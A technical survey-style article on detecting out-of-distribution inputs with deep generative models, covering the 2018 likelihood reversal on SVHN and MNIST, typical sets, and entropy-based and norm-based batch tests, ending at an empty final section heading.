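# Typicality and density as criteria for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

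## Detecting unfamiliar inputs by their density

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from a different distribution than the model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution. The oldest method fits a probability model to the training data and flags any input with low probability density under that model. In 2018 several research groups found that this method could fail badly on images. One response was to replace density with typicality. An input is typical if it lies in the region that holds most of the probability, however high or low the density is there.

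Neural networks can give confident answers to inputs unlike their training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which may confidently label a picture of an airplane as one or the other. A detector placed in front of the classifier would let the system abstain or refer the case to a person, which matters most in fields like medicine. The detector usually has only one input to work with. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) point out in *WAIC, but Why?* that an online service may get one request from each anonymous user, and that each user may draw on a different source of data.

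The distribution can change in two ways. Under what Li and colleagues call covariate shift, the old labels still apply (a cartoon of a cat is still a cat). Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model was not trained on, so any label it gives is wrong. Li and colleagues distinguish both from anomaly or outlier detection, which looks for inputs that differ a lot from the other data points. A photograph of a hairless cat may be very unusual among cat photographs and still come from the same distribution, in which case an outlier detector should flag it but an OOD detector should not.

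A classifier's internal signals can miss unfamiliar inputs because the classifier only has to learn the features its task needs. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by how far their features lay from those of the training images, and did barely better than guessing. Choi and colleagues give a contrived example in which a network that can solve its task from the first pixel alone will be confident about any image with a familiar first pixel. Training a second classifier to separate normal inputs from anomalous ones requires examples of the anomalies in advance. A density model needs neither labels nor anomalies, and it uses the whole input.

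### Density and the threshold rule

Density is probability per unit of volume at a point. To get a probability from it, one has to add it up over a region:

$$P(\Omega) = \int_\Omega p(x)\,dx$$

If heights in a population follow a normal distribution with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, the density at the mean is about 0.057 per centimetre, so roughly 5.7% of people are within half a centimetre of the mean. When height is measured in metres, the density at the same point is about 5.7 per metre, which is greater than 1 and so cannot be a probability. The probability of any exact height, to infinitely many decimal places, is zero.

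Papers on OOD detection mostly use "likelihood" to mean the density or probability that a model gives to an input. In statistics, the word refers to a function of the model's parameters with the data held fixed. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) note this difference in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, but use the word in the first sense.

The threshold rule goes back, in the neural-network literature, to Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. His concern was industrial: it was hard to demonstrate that a trained network would go on producing reliable outputs in routine use, and novel input data were an important potential source of error. He proposed a quantitative measure of novelty, related it to the reliability of the network's outputs, and demonstrated it on the monitoring of oil flow in multiphase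 pipelines. The rule that later authors take from him is short. Fit a density model $p$ to the training inputs, choose a threshold $\lambda$, and flag $x$ as OOD if

$$p(x) < \lambda$$

The intuition is that where the density is low, the classifier saw few training examples and has little basis for a decision. (The rule also gives the best possible ranking if OOD inputs are spread uniformly, as Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show, though that is an assumption about inputs nobody has seen.)

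A common way to choose $\lambda$ is to accept a fixed share of in-distribution data; *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) gives 95% as an example. For the heights above, this means flagging anyone shorter than about 161 cm or taller than about 189 cm. The 5% of the original population outside those limits are false positives. Suppose a second population has a mean of 162 cm and the same spread. The rule flags about 46% of its members, which is the detection rate (also called the true positive rate, or the power of the test). The other 54% have heights that are ordinary in the first population, so no choice of density model will distinguish them from its members.

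A researcher can set the false positive rate using only in-distribution data. The detection rate depends on which OOD inputs appear, so a researcher can only measure it on particular examples.

Raising the threshold catches more OOD inputs but also produces more false alarms. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false positive rate for every threshold and take the area under the curve, the AUROC. The AUROC equals the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more suspicious than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For the two populations of heights, the AUROC is about 0.83. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector systematically ranks OOD inputs as more familiar than in-distribution ones.

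### Models that compute a density for an image

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers (three colour values per pixel), and no textbook distribution describes how they vary together. Researchers therefore turned to deep generative models, which are neural networks that learn a distribution from examples and can usually produce new samples from it. Most of the evidence on using density to detect unfamiliar inputs comes from three families of these models.

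An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, takes the pixel values in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it; the product of all the predictions is the probability of the image. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a shorter code and reconstructs it from there, and it gives a lower bound on the log density rather than the exact value. A normalizing flow maps each image $x$ invertibly to a latent code $z = f(x)$ with the same number of dimensions, and training pushes the codes of the training images towards a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. (Generative adversarial networks, another well-known family, mostly drop out of this literature because nobody has a good way to evaluate their likelihoods.)

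With a flow, the density of an image follows exactly from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p_x(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the log density of the latent code under the Gaussian. The second is the log of the Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches or squeezes volume around $x$. The height example shows why the second term is needed. Converting each height to $z = (x - 175)/7$ gives a standard Gaussian, whose density at its centre is about 0.399. The map shrinks every interval by a factor of 7, so the density per centimetre at 175 cm is 0.399 divided by 7, the same 0.057 as before.

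The determinant of a map on thousands of dimensions would normally take a great deal of computation, so flow designers choose layers whose determinants are easy to compute. A typical layer splits the input in two, leaves one half unchanged, and uses that half to compute a scale and a shift for each value in the other half. This layer is easy to invert, and its log determinant is the sum of the log scales. Many such layers in sequence make an expressive model, provided the values are mixed between layers so that the same half does not always stay fixed.

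### The reversal of 2018

By 2018 these models produced convincing images, and it seemed natural to expect them to detect foreign ones too. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* with Glow, then a new normalizing flow. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and another on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale thumbnails of clothing). Then they computed the likelihood of images from two other sets in the same formats, SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Their copies of Glow were small enough to fit on one graphics processor, but reached 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, not much worse than the original's 3.35.

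Bits per dimension is the negative log likelihood in base 2, divided by the number of values in the image. Lower means more likely.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test images | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, training images | 2.902 |
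| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.833 |

In both cases the model assigned higher likelihood to the foreign images than to the images it had trained on. A difference of 1.075 bits per dimension over 3,072 dimensions is about 3,300 bits, so on average the density of an image of a house number exceeded that of a CIFAR-10 test image by a factor with roughly a thousand digits.

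Nalisnick and colleagues found that the whole histogram of scores had shifted, so a few strange images in the foreign sets did not cause the reversal. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same reversal on both pairs of datasets. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained copies of Glow left the reversal almost unchanged, and stopping the training early would not have helped, because SVHN scored higher than CIFAR-10 throughout training. The effect ran in only one direction, since a Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood.

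The change-of-variables formula was an obvious possible cause, so Nalisnick and colleagues examined its two terms separately. The latent codes of the SVHN house numbers had slightly lower density than those of CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but the Jacobian term more than made up the difference. They then trained a version of Glow in which the Jacobian determinant is the same for every input and so cannot affect how images rank, but SVHN images still received higher density than CIFAR-10 images.

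"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" gives a statistical explanation for why models trained on CIFAR-10 assign higher likelihoods to SVHN. The two datasets have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them. Its variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, against 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. If the log density curves downward away from the shared average, the dataset that stays closer to the average will score higher. In the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For the constant-Jacobian version of Glow, a second-order approximation predicts the reversal whatever the model's weights. The paper calls the approximation crude, and it does not carry over directly to the ordinary version. But it correctly predicted that fading images towards mid-grey, which reduces their variance, would raise their likelihood. Completely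 uniform images had the highest likelihood of any tested, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

Choi and colleagues independently found the same reversal. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the foreign set, the threshold rule had an AUROC of 0.075, meaning it would rank a random SVHN image as more suspicious than a random CIFAR-10 test image about one time in thirteen. For a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC was 0.423.

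Flagging high densities instead of low ones would catch SVHN but miss nearly everything else. In the same experiments, flagging low densities detected random noise perfectly and separated small ImageNet photographs from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.938. It also worked well outside images. Choi and colleagues trained a VAE only on normal credit-card transactions, and its likelihood detected fraudulent ones with an AUROC of 0.946, not far below the 0.991 of a classifier trained on examples of fraud. Foreign inputs may well rarely receive higher densities than normal ones in data of that kind, which is the premise of *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026). But the 2018 results showed that foreign inputs do not always have low densities, so a user who does not know what kind of foreign input to expect cannot tell in advance whether the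 rule will work.

The result has held up, although these experiments are old and tested models that the field no longer uses. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, describe the failure of CIFAR-10 models on SVHN and MNIST as widely replicated, and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls it the "likelihood paradox". The threshold rule is also still used, if only as a baseline. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes it in a benchmark on recordings of brain activity.

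The CIFAR-10 model never generates images that look like SVHN's house numbers, even though it assigns them such high density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) point this out in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They took it as a hint that a detector should check whether an input belongs to the typical set, the region from which a model draws nearly all its samples. Their Fashion-MNIST model gave an entirely black image the highest density of any input they had tried, though nobody had ever seen the model generate one.

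## Typical sets and why the densest point is almost never drawn

A model may almost never generate the image to which it assigns the highest density, because probability depends on volume as well as density. The region around the densest point can have so little volume that the model rarely generates samples there, despite the high density. The effect is small for a single variable such as height, where a person of exactly average height is at the densest point and is also ordinary. Volume matters far more for images, which have thousands of dimensions.

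### Density and volume in a Gaussian

The standard example is a Gaussian whose coordinates are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In $d$ dimensions its density is

$$p(x) = (2\pi)^{-d/2}\, e^{-\|x\|^2/2}$$

where $\|x\|$ is the norm of $x$, meaning its distance from the origin. The density is highest at the origin and falls off equally in every direction.

Draws from this Gaussian almost never land near the origin. The squared norm of a draw is a sum of $d$ squared normal variables. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $d$ is 3,072, so the squared norm is about 3,072, give or take 78, and the norm is about 55.4, give or take 0.7. The standard deviation of the norm stays close to 0.7 as $d$ grows. Nearly all draws therefore lie in a thin shell around the sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$,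 a result known as the Gaussian annulus theorem.

The shell is where it is because of how quickly volume grows with distance. A thin shell at distance $r$ from the origin has a volume proportional to $r^{d-1}$, so the probability of landing in it is proportional to

$$r^{d-1}\, e^{-r^2/2}$$

The first factor grows with $r$ and the second shrinks. Their product peaks at $r = \sqrt{d-1}$, which is again about 55.4. The table compares shells of equal thickness with the one at 55.4. Its values are differences in natural logarithms, in nats, where 1 nat is a factor of about 2.7.

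| Distance from the origin | Log density | Log volume of the shell | Log probability of the shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.7 | +1,152 | −2,129 | −977 |
| 50 | +286 | −316 | −30 |
| 55.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | −264 | +244 | −20 |
| 110.9 | −4,608 | +2,129 | −2,479 |

Moving inwards from 55.4 to 50 raises the density enormously, but the volume shrinks by an even larger factor, so the shell at 50 is more than ten trillion times less probable than the shell at 55.4. The shell at 60 is nearly a billion times less probable than the shell at 55.4, because the density falls faster than the volume grows.

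The log density at the origin exceeds that of a typical draw by half the draw's squared norm, or about 1,536 nats, which makes the ratio of densities a number with 668 digits. Across draws, log density has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{d/2}$, about 39 nats, so the origin lies about 39 standard deviations above the average log density. The gap grows in proportion to $d$, while the standard deviation grows only with $\sqrt{d}$, so the problem is hard to notice in low dimensions. In one dimension, the gap is 0.5 nats and the standard deviation is 0.71.

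Choi and colleagues used this argument in 2018 to question the threshold rule even for a perfect density model. Their example was a Gaussian in 784 dimensions (the number of pixels in an MNIST digit), where the origin has the maximum likelihood but nearly all the probability lies about 28 units away. Nalisnick and colleagues illustrated the same point with a Gaussian centred on an all-grey image, with every pixel at 128. They showed that its samples never resemble that image, even though the image has the highest density.

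### Entropy and the typical set

For the Gaussian one can name the shell directly. For other distributions one needs a description that does not mention distance from a centre, and information theory has one, based on how probable a draw usually is. The entropy of a distribution is the average of minus log density over draws from it:

$$H = -\int p(x)\log p(x)\,dx$$

For discrete outcomes, such as coin tosses, probability replaces density and a sum replaces the integral. The negative base-2 logarithm of an outcome's probability is then roughly the number of bits the best code uses for that outcome, and the entropy is the average code length.

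Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The most probable single sequence is 1,000 heads. It is about $10^{70}$ times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads, but there are more than $10^{290}$ sequences with 600 heads, so nobody will ever see the coin land heads every time.

The typical set makes this precise. For sequences of $N$ independent draws from $p$, the $(\varepsilon, N)$-typical set contains every sequence whose average minus log probability (or density) lies within $\varepsilon$ of the entropy:

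$$\left|-\frac{1}{N}\log p(x_1,\dots,x_N) - H\right| \le \varepsilon$$

The coin has an entropy of 0.971 bits per toss. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.03 bits, the typical set for 1,000 tosses consists of the sequences with between 549 and 651 heads. About 99.9% of runs fall in it, although it contains only about 0.1% of the possible sequences. The sequence of 1,000 heads comes to 0.737 bits per toss, well below the entropy, so the set excludes it.

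The theorem behind this is the asymptotic equipartition property. As $N$ grows,

$$-\frac{1}{N}\log p(x_1,\dots,x_N) \to H$$

For independent draws the proof is short. The probability of the sequence is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and the left side is the average of $N$ independent terms $-\log p(x_n)$. By the law of large numbers, that average converges to its expected value, which is the entropy by definition. So for large enough $N$, the typical set has probability greater than $1-\varepsilon$. All its members have roughly the same probability (hence "equipartition"), and its volume is at most $e^{N(H+\varepsilon)}$ when the logarithms are natural. The smallest set with that much probability would start with the most probable sequences, so it would include the 1,000 heads, which the typical set excludes. But Nalisnick and colleagues note that the two sets are of the same order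 in size.

The definition gives back the Gaussian shell when one sets $N$ to 1. Take a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. Its entropy is

$$H = d\log\sigma + \frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{d}{2}$$

and minus the log density of a point $x$ is

$$-\log p(x) = d\log\sigma + \frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{\|x-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The first two terms cancel when one subtracts, so $x$ belongs to the typical set if

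$$\frac{1}{2}\left|\,d - \frac{\|x-\mu\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right| \le \varepsilon$$

For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, the gap between a point's negative log-density and the entropy is half the absolute difference between $d$ and the point's squared norm. The typical set contains the points whose gap is at most $\varepsilon$, so it always includes points at distance exactly $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin. If $d$ is 3,072 and $\varepsilon$ is 100 nats, the set is the shell between distances 53.6 and 57.2 from the origin, which holds about 99% of draws. The origin is the densest point, but it is outside the set because its gap is 1,536 nats.

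For this distribution, comparing the log density with the entropy is almost the same test as comparing the norm with $\sqrt{d}$. Both depend on $x$ only through its norm, and near the sphere the gap in log density is about 55 times the gap in norm. The tests differ only far from the sphere. The origin and a point at twice the sphere's radius are equally far from it, but their log densities differ from the average by 1,536 and 4,608 nats respectively. Detectors of both kinds exist, but nothing so far guarantees that the two criteria agree for any other distribution.

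### From long sequences to a single image

The equipartition property concerns long sequences, while a detector usually has one image. With $N = 1$, we can still define the set of images whose negative log density lies within $\varepsilon$ of the entropy, but the theorem does not guarantee that this set has high probability.

The Gaussian escapes the difficulty because its coordinates are themselves independent draws, which makes one point in 3,072 dimensions a sequence of length 3,072. Bobkov and Madiman (2011), in *Concentration of the information in data with log-concave distributions*, write the deviation out for the standard normal:

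$$-\log p(x) - H = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{x_i^2 - 1}{2}$$

Each term has mean 0 and variance one half, and adding up 3,072 of them gives the standard deviation of 39 nats. Nalisnick and colleagues justify applying the definition to a single input in a footnote. They say that when a high-dimensional density factorises into one density per coordinate, the definition can apply across the dimensions of one input instead of across many inputs.

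The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, since neighbouring pixels usually have nearly the same colour. So the footnote covers the Gaussian but doesn't establish whether anything similar is true of images.

Independence is more than the theorem strictly needs. Shannon, McMillan and Breiman proved it for discrete sequences that are stationary and ergodic, and Barron and Orey later extended it to densities. Stationary means that the statistics are the same at every position in the sequence, and ergodic means, roughly, that one long enough sequence displays all of them. Bobkov and Madiman, who recount this history, ask whether minus log density concentrates around the entropy in high dimensions generally, and reply that there is no reason why it should. They then prove that it does for log-concave densities, a class in which the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. For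 such a density in $d$ dimensions, and for $s$ between 0 and 2,

$$P\left(\frac{1}{d}\left|-\log p(x) - H\right| \ge s\right) \le 3e^{-s^2 d/16}$$

In 3,072 dimensions, the negative log density of a draw therefore differs from the entropy by more than 0.2 nats per dimension less than 0.14% of the time. The bound is loose for a Gaussian, where 0.2 nats per dimension is more than 15 standard deviations. But it does not require independence, and within the class it justifies treating the distribution as nearly uniform over its typical set.

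In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) accept the Gaussian example but object that the typical set is hard to extend beyond simple cases, such as independent coordinates, without losing the concentration that made it useful. The set can always be defined, but they know of concentration results only for log-concave densities and stationary ergodic processes, and they argue that neither describes the general distributions found in practical applications.

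The objection seems right for photographs. Under a log-concave density, the midpoint between two images is at least as dense as the less dense of the two. But the midpoint between a photograph of a frog and one of a ship is a double exposure, and ordinary photograph collections contain hardly any of those. Stationarity also fails, because the sky tends to be at the top of the image.

One could try to restore independence by working with the latent codes of a normalizing flow, which should follow a standard Gaussian, where the theory holds exactly. Wang and colleagues find the idea appealing but suspect that recovering the right transformation may take far more data, or better models, than generating plausible images does. Measurements by Choi and colleagues support this suspicion. Their Glow models should have placed CIFAR-10 codes about 55.4 from the origin, but the codes of the three datasets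 they measured, including CIFAR-10, had average norms between 42 and 54. The norm of a true Gaussian draw has a standard deviation of only 0.7, so even an average of 54 is two standard deviations too low.

### A mixture with no typical log density

A small change to the Gaussian example stops its draws from concentrating near a single sphere. Suppose a fair coin decides whether each draw comes from the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions or from a Gaussian with the same centre and twice the standard deviation. The draws then concentrate near two spheres, with radii of 55.4 and 110.9. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) describe the same effect for a mixture of this form in 1,000 dimensions in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*.

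A draw from the narrow Gaussian has a minus log density of about 4,360 nats, and a draw from the wide one about 6,489. The standard deviation within each group is again 39 nats. The entropy of the mixture is the average over both groups, about 5,424 nats. Both groups lie about 1,065 nats from that value, or 27 of their own standard deviations, so practically no draw comes near it.

With $\varepsilon$ at 100 nats, which suited the single Gaussian, the typical set now contains practically none of the draws. It contains only points at a distance of about 72 from the origin, in the empty space between the two spheres. A detector that followed the definition literally would accept those points and reject practically everything the mixture produces.

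In practice, a user would widen $\varepsilon$ until the set admits 99% of held-out draws. That takes an $\varepsilon$ of about 1,156 nats, and the set then covers distances from 54 to 114. It still excludes the origin, so the criterion keeps some of its value, but it includes the whole gap between the spheres.

The mixture violates each of the conditions that would have ensured concentration. Its coordinates are uncorrelated but not independent, since a few dozen of them are enough to tell which Gaussian produced the draw. They all have the same distribution and are stationary, but they are not ergodic, because a single draw has only one of the two variances, however long it is. The mixture is also not log-concave, because its log density curves upwards where the wide Gaussian takes over from the narrow one.

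The original theorem still applies to sequences of independent draws from the mixture. About half the draws in a long sequence come from each Gaussian, and their average negative log density converges to 5,424 nats. Over 1,000 draws, the standard deviation of the average is about 34 nats. Someone who receives inputs in large batches from one source can rely on this, but it doesn't help someone who has to judge a single input.

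### Log density among natural images

In the Gaussian example, the densest point is almost never drawn, and the log densities of the draws cluster around one value. These two properties don't always occur together. For models of natural images, there is good evidence for the first and fairly strong evidence against the second.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for the densest images under diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from it step by step. They stopped the ordinary process at a chosen noise level and steered from there towards the densest image. Steering from a high noise level tended to give blank images, from a moderate level cartoon-like drawings, and from a low level blurry photographs. These images had far higher likelihood than any the ordinary process returned in practice, even though the training data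 contained no cartoons. On a dataset of faces, the likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image. So modern image models, like the early flow model of Fashion-MNIST with its all-black image, have very dense regions that they almost never sample, and the images there are plain.

The Glow results of 2018 were an early sign that a learned image density may not behave like a Gaussian. For any Gaussian, the log density at the densest point exceeds the average log density by half a nat, or 0.72 bits, per dimension. If the density that Glow learned from CIFAR-10 had been a well-fitted Gaussian, no image could have scored higher than the average CIFAR-10 image by more than that. But house numbers from SVHN scored higher by 1.075 bits per dimension on average, and completely uniform images by almost 2.9.

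Guth and colleagues trained a network to estimate the log density of ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with accuracy comparable to the best existing models. The values covered a broad range, from heavily textured images at the low end to sparse ones at the high end. They followed a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve best known from the statistics of extremes. In the Gaussian, the trade-off between volume and density puts nearly all the probability in one narrow band of log densities. Among the photographs, volume grew almost exactly as fast as density fell over a wide range, so no single narrow band held nearly all the probability.

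These values are a network's estimates, and they can't be checked directly because nobody knows the true density of photographs. But two networks trained on separate sets of images gave nearly identical values, so the breadth of the distribution is unlikely to be an accident of one training set, though a bias in their shared design is harder to rule out. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) builds on this finding and treats the broad distribution of likelihoods as a property of natural images that artificial training images should reproduce.

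If the estimates are right, photographs of an empty sky and of dense foliage resemble draws from the two halves of the mixture, with many images falling between them. One can still compute the entropy of such a distribution and compare a single image with it. But an interval wide enough to include both the sky and the foliage can also include many out-of-distribution images with a moderate amount of detail.

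## Entropy-based and norm-based tests and their results

Negative log density can vary widely between photographs, but its average over a batch of independent photographs approaches the entropy as the batch grows. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues used this fact to build a detector that takes $M$ inputs at a time, all from one source, and checks whether their average negative log likelihood is close to the entropy. In 2018, Choi and colleagues had tried a test that measures how far a single input's latent code lies from the sphere where a high-dimensional Gaussian concentrates. The two tests are almost the same on a Gaussian, but they gave very different results on images.

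### The entropy-based test

The test needs a trained density model $p$, its training set, and some in-distribution inputs that the model did not see in training. The user carries out the first three steps in advance:

1. Compute minus log likelihood for every training input and take the average. This number, $\hat H$, is the estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw $K$ batches of $M$ inputs from the held-out set, with replacement. For each batch, compute the average minus log likelihood and record its absolute difference from $\hat H$.
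3. Set the threshold $\varepsilon$ at a high percentile of the $K$ recorded differences, such as the 99th.
4. When a new batch arrives, flag it as OOD if

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat H\right| > \varepsilon$$

Steps 2 and 3 are a bootstrap, which estimates how much a statistic varies by resampling the existing data. The threshold depends on $M$, so each batch size needs its own. The test works with any model whose likelihood one can compute or closely approximate, and it needs no examples of OOD inputs.

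The batches in step 2 come from held-out data because models assign slightly higher likelihoods to training images than to new images from the same distribution. In the Glow experiments of 2018, the average log likelihood of CIFAR-10 training images was about 166 nats higher than that of test images. With a threshold based on training images, the test would flag large batches of ordinary test images as out-of-distribution.

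Nalisnick and colleagues used $K = 50$ bootstrap batches and the 99th percentile, and found that using more batches made no marked difference. But the 99th percentile of 50 numbers falls between the two largest, so the expected false positive rate is around 2% to 4% rather than the nominal 1%. The rates they measured on images ranged from 0% to 5%.

Step 1 departs from the theory by estimating the model's entropy from the training set. Entropy is an average over draws from the model, so the natural estimate would use images the model generates. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this and it worked much worse. With a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on NotMNIST (images of the letters A to J in many typefaces), the test flagged every NotMNIST batch of 25 when the entropy came from the training set, and none when it came from generated images. With a Glow trained on ImageNet, using generated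 images reduced the share of SVHN batches flagged at $M = 2$ from 78% to 29%. Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the difference mostly to the generated images having more spread-out likelihoods, and suspected that better models would narrow it.

*Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes* (2021) explains the result by distinguishing goodness-of-fit tests from OOD tests. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether a batch came from the model, so the right reference is the average over the model's own draws. An OOD test checks whether the batch came from the same distribution as the training data, which an imperfect model only approximates. On this account, the training-set average works better because the user wants an OOD test. The successful version of the test therefore checks whether new inputs score about as well as the training data did, rather than whether they belong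 to the model's typical set.

With a batch of one, the test flags $x$ if

$$-\log p(x) > \hat H + \varepsilon \quad\text{or}\quad -\log p(x) < \hat H - \varepsilon$$

The left-hand condition is the old threshold rule, and the right-hand condition adds an upper limit on the density. For a single input, typicality in this sense is therefore a two-sided threshold on density. A house-number image with a density far above those of the CIFAR-10 images now fails, but an out-of-distribution image with a log density in the usual range for CIFAR-10 passes both rules.

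### The norm-based test and the Jacobian term

The norm-based test applies only to normalizing flows. Choi and colleagues mapped each image to its latent code $z = f(x)$ and scored it by its distance from the sphere of radius $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55.4:

$$\big|\,\|f(x)\| - \sqrt{d}\,\big|$$

They meant it as a baseline that accounts for typicality. Nalisnick and colleagues later adapted it to batches, called it the "annulus method", and set its threshold with the same bootstrap they used for their own test. They described it as essentially their test, with the entropy known exactly because the latent distribution is Gaussian.

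The change-of-variables formula for a flow shows how the two tests differ. With a standard Gaussian as the latent distribution, it becomes

$$-\log p_x(x) = \frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{\|f(x)\|^2}{2} - \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The entropy-based test uses the whole right-hand side, while the norm-based test uses only $\|f(x)\|$ and ignores the Jacobian term. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) therefore notes that distance from the origin measures typicality only if the flow preserves volume. A determinant that is the same for every input would also work, since its logarithm would only add a constant. In an ordinary Glow model, the determinant varies from image to image.

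The gap in log-likelihood between CIFAR-10 and SVHN comes mainly from the Jacobian term. The gap is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 2,290 nats per image, while moving a latent code from the sphere all the way to the origin raises its log density by only 1,536 nats. Differences in norm therefore could not have produced the whole gap. In the Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues examined, they contributed nothing to it, because SVHN's latent codes lay slightly farther from the origin than CIFAR-10's. A test that uses only the norm can barely distinguish the two datasets, because their norms are nearly identical and the test leaves out the Jacobian term.

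Choi and colleagues reasoned that SVHN's high likelihood implies codes closer to the origin than those of the training data. This follows for a flow with a constant Jacobian term, but not for Glow.

### Results on batches

In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues experimented mainly on the dataset pairs where density thresholding had failed the year before. They used 5,000 in-distribution test images to set the threshold, divided another 5,000 images into batches, and counted how many batches each test flagged. They repeated this ten times with new random splits. The models are long out of use, so the figures show how the criteria behaved but give little indication of what a current detector could do.

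The table gives the results for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 column contains false positives, which statisticians call type-I errors.

| Test | Batch size | CIFAR-10 flagged | SVHN flagged | ImageNet flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-based | 2 | 1% | 42% | 64% |
| Entropy-based | 10 | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Entropy-based | 25 | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Norm-based | 2 | 2% | 9% | 87% |
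| Norm-based | 10 | 3% | 19% | 100% |
| Norm-based | 25 | 4% | 35% | 100% |

The entropy-based test solved the original problem of detecting SVHN images when it received them in batches of ten ($M = 10$). The norm-based test still missed about two thirds of SVHN batches at $M = 25$. But it did better than the entropy-based test on pairs of ImageNet images, so the Jacobian term does not always help and can obscure a difference that is clear in the latent codes.

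The same thing happened with a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST. The norm-based test flagged 96% of NotMNIST pairs, against 8% for the entropy-based test, but it flagged no MNIST batches at any of the three sizes. Nalisnick and colleagues found that surprising because the two tests are closely related. They suggested that their own test might benefit from the information in the Jacobian term, and pointed out that a flow with a Gaussian latent distribution doesn't necessarily map its data to a Gaussian.

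The entropy-based test's performance also depended on the model. All three models below were trained on Fashion-MNIST, and each cell lists the shares of batches flagged at batch sizes of 2, 10 and 25.

| Model | Fashion-MNIST (false positives) | MNIST | NotMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 2%, 2%, 1% | 14%, 100%, 100% | 8%, 69%, 100% |
| PixelCNN | 3%, 4%, 5% | 56%, 100%, 100% | 1%, 1%, 1% |
| VAE | 3%, 4%, 4% | 37%, 94%, 96% | 99%, 100%, 100% |

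With the VAE, the test could detect NotMNIST from a batch of two images. With PixelCNN, it failed even on batches of 25, flagging them less often than in-distribution batches. PixelCNN would have seemed the best of the three models if they had been tested only on MNIST.

The choice of training set mattered too. For a Glow trained on SVHN, the test flagged 98% of CIFAR-10 pairs and all ImageNet pairs, though density thresholding already worked well in that case. For a Glow trained on ImageNet, it flagged 78% of SVHN pairs but only 2% of CIFAR-10 pairs, rising to 20% at $M = 10$ and 74% at $M = 25$. Nalisnick and colleagues expect varied training data to cause trouble in general, because a model with higher entropy has a larger typical set, which is more likely to contain inputs from another source.

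Much of the entropy-based test's success seems to come from comparing average log likelihoods at all, and little from how it compares them. Nalisnick and colleagues also ran a standard two-sample t-test, which checks whether two averages differ, on the log likelihoods of the batch and the training set. With the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the t-test flagged 44% of SVHN pairs and the entropy-based test flagged 42%. In nearly every experiment with batches of 10 or 25, the two tests were within about two percentage points of each other. The entropy-based test had a clearer advantage on pairs of MNIST images, where it flagged 56% under PixelCNN and 37% under the VAE, compared with 23% and 20% for the t-test.

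### Sources with matching likelihoods

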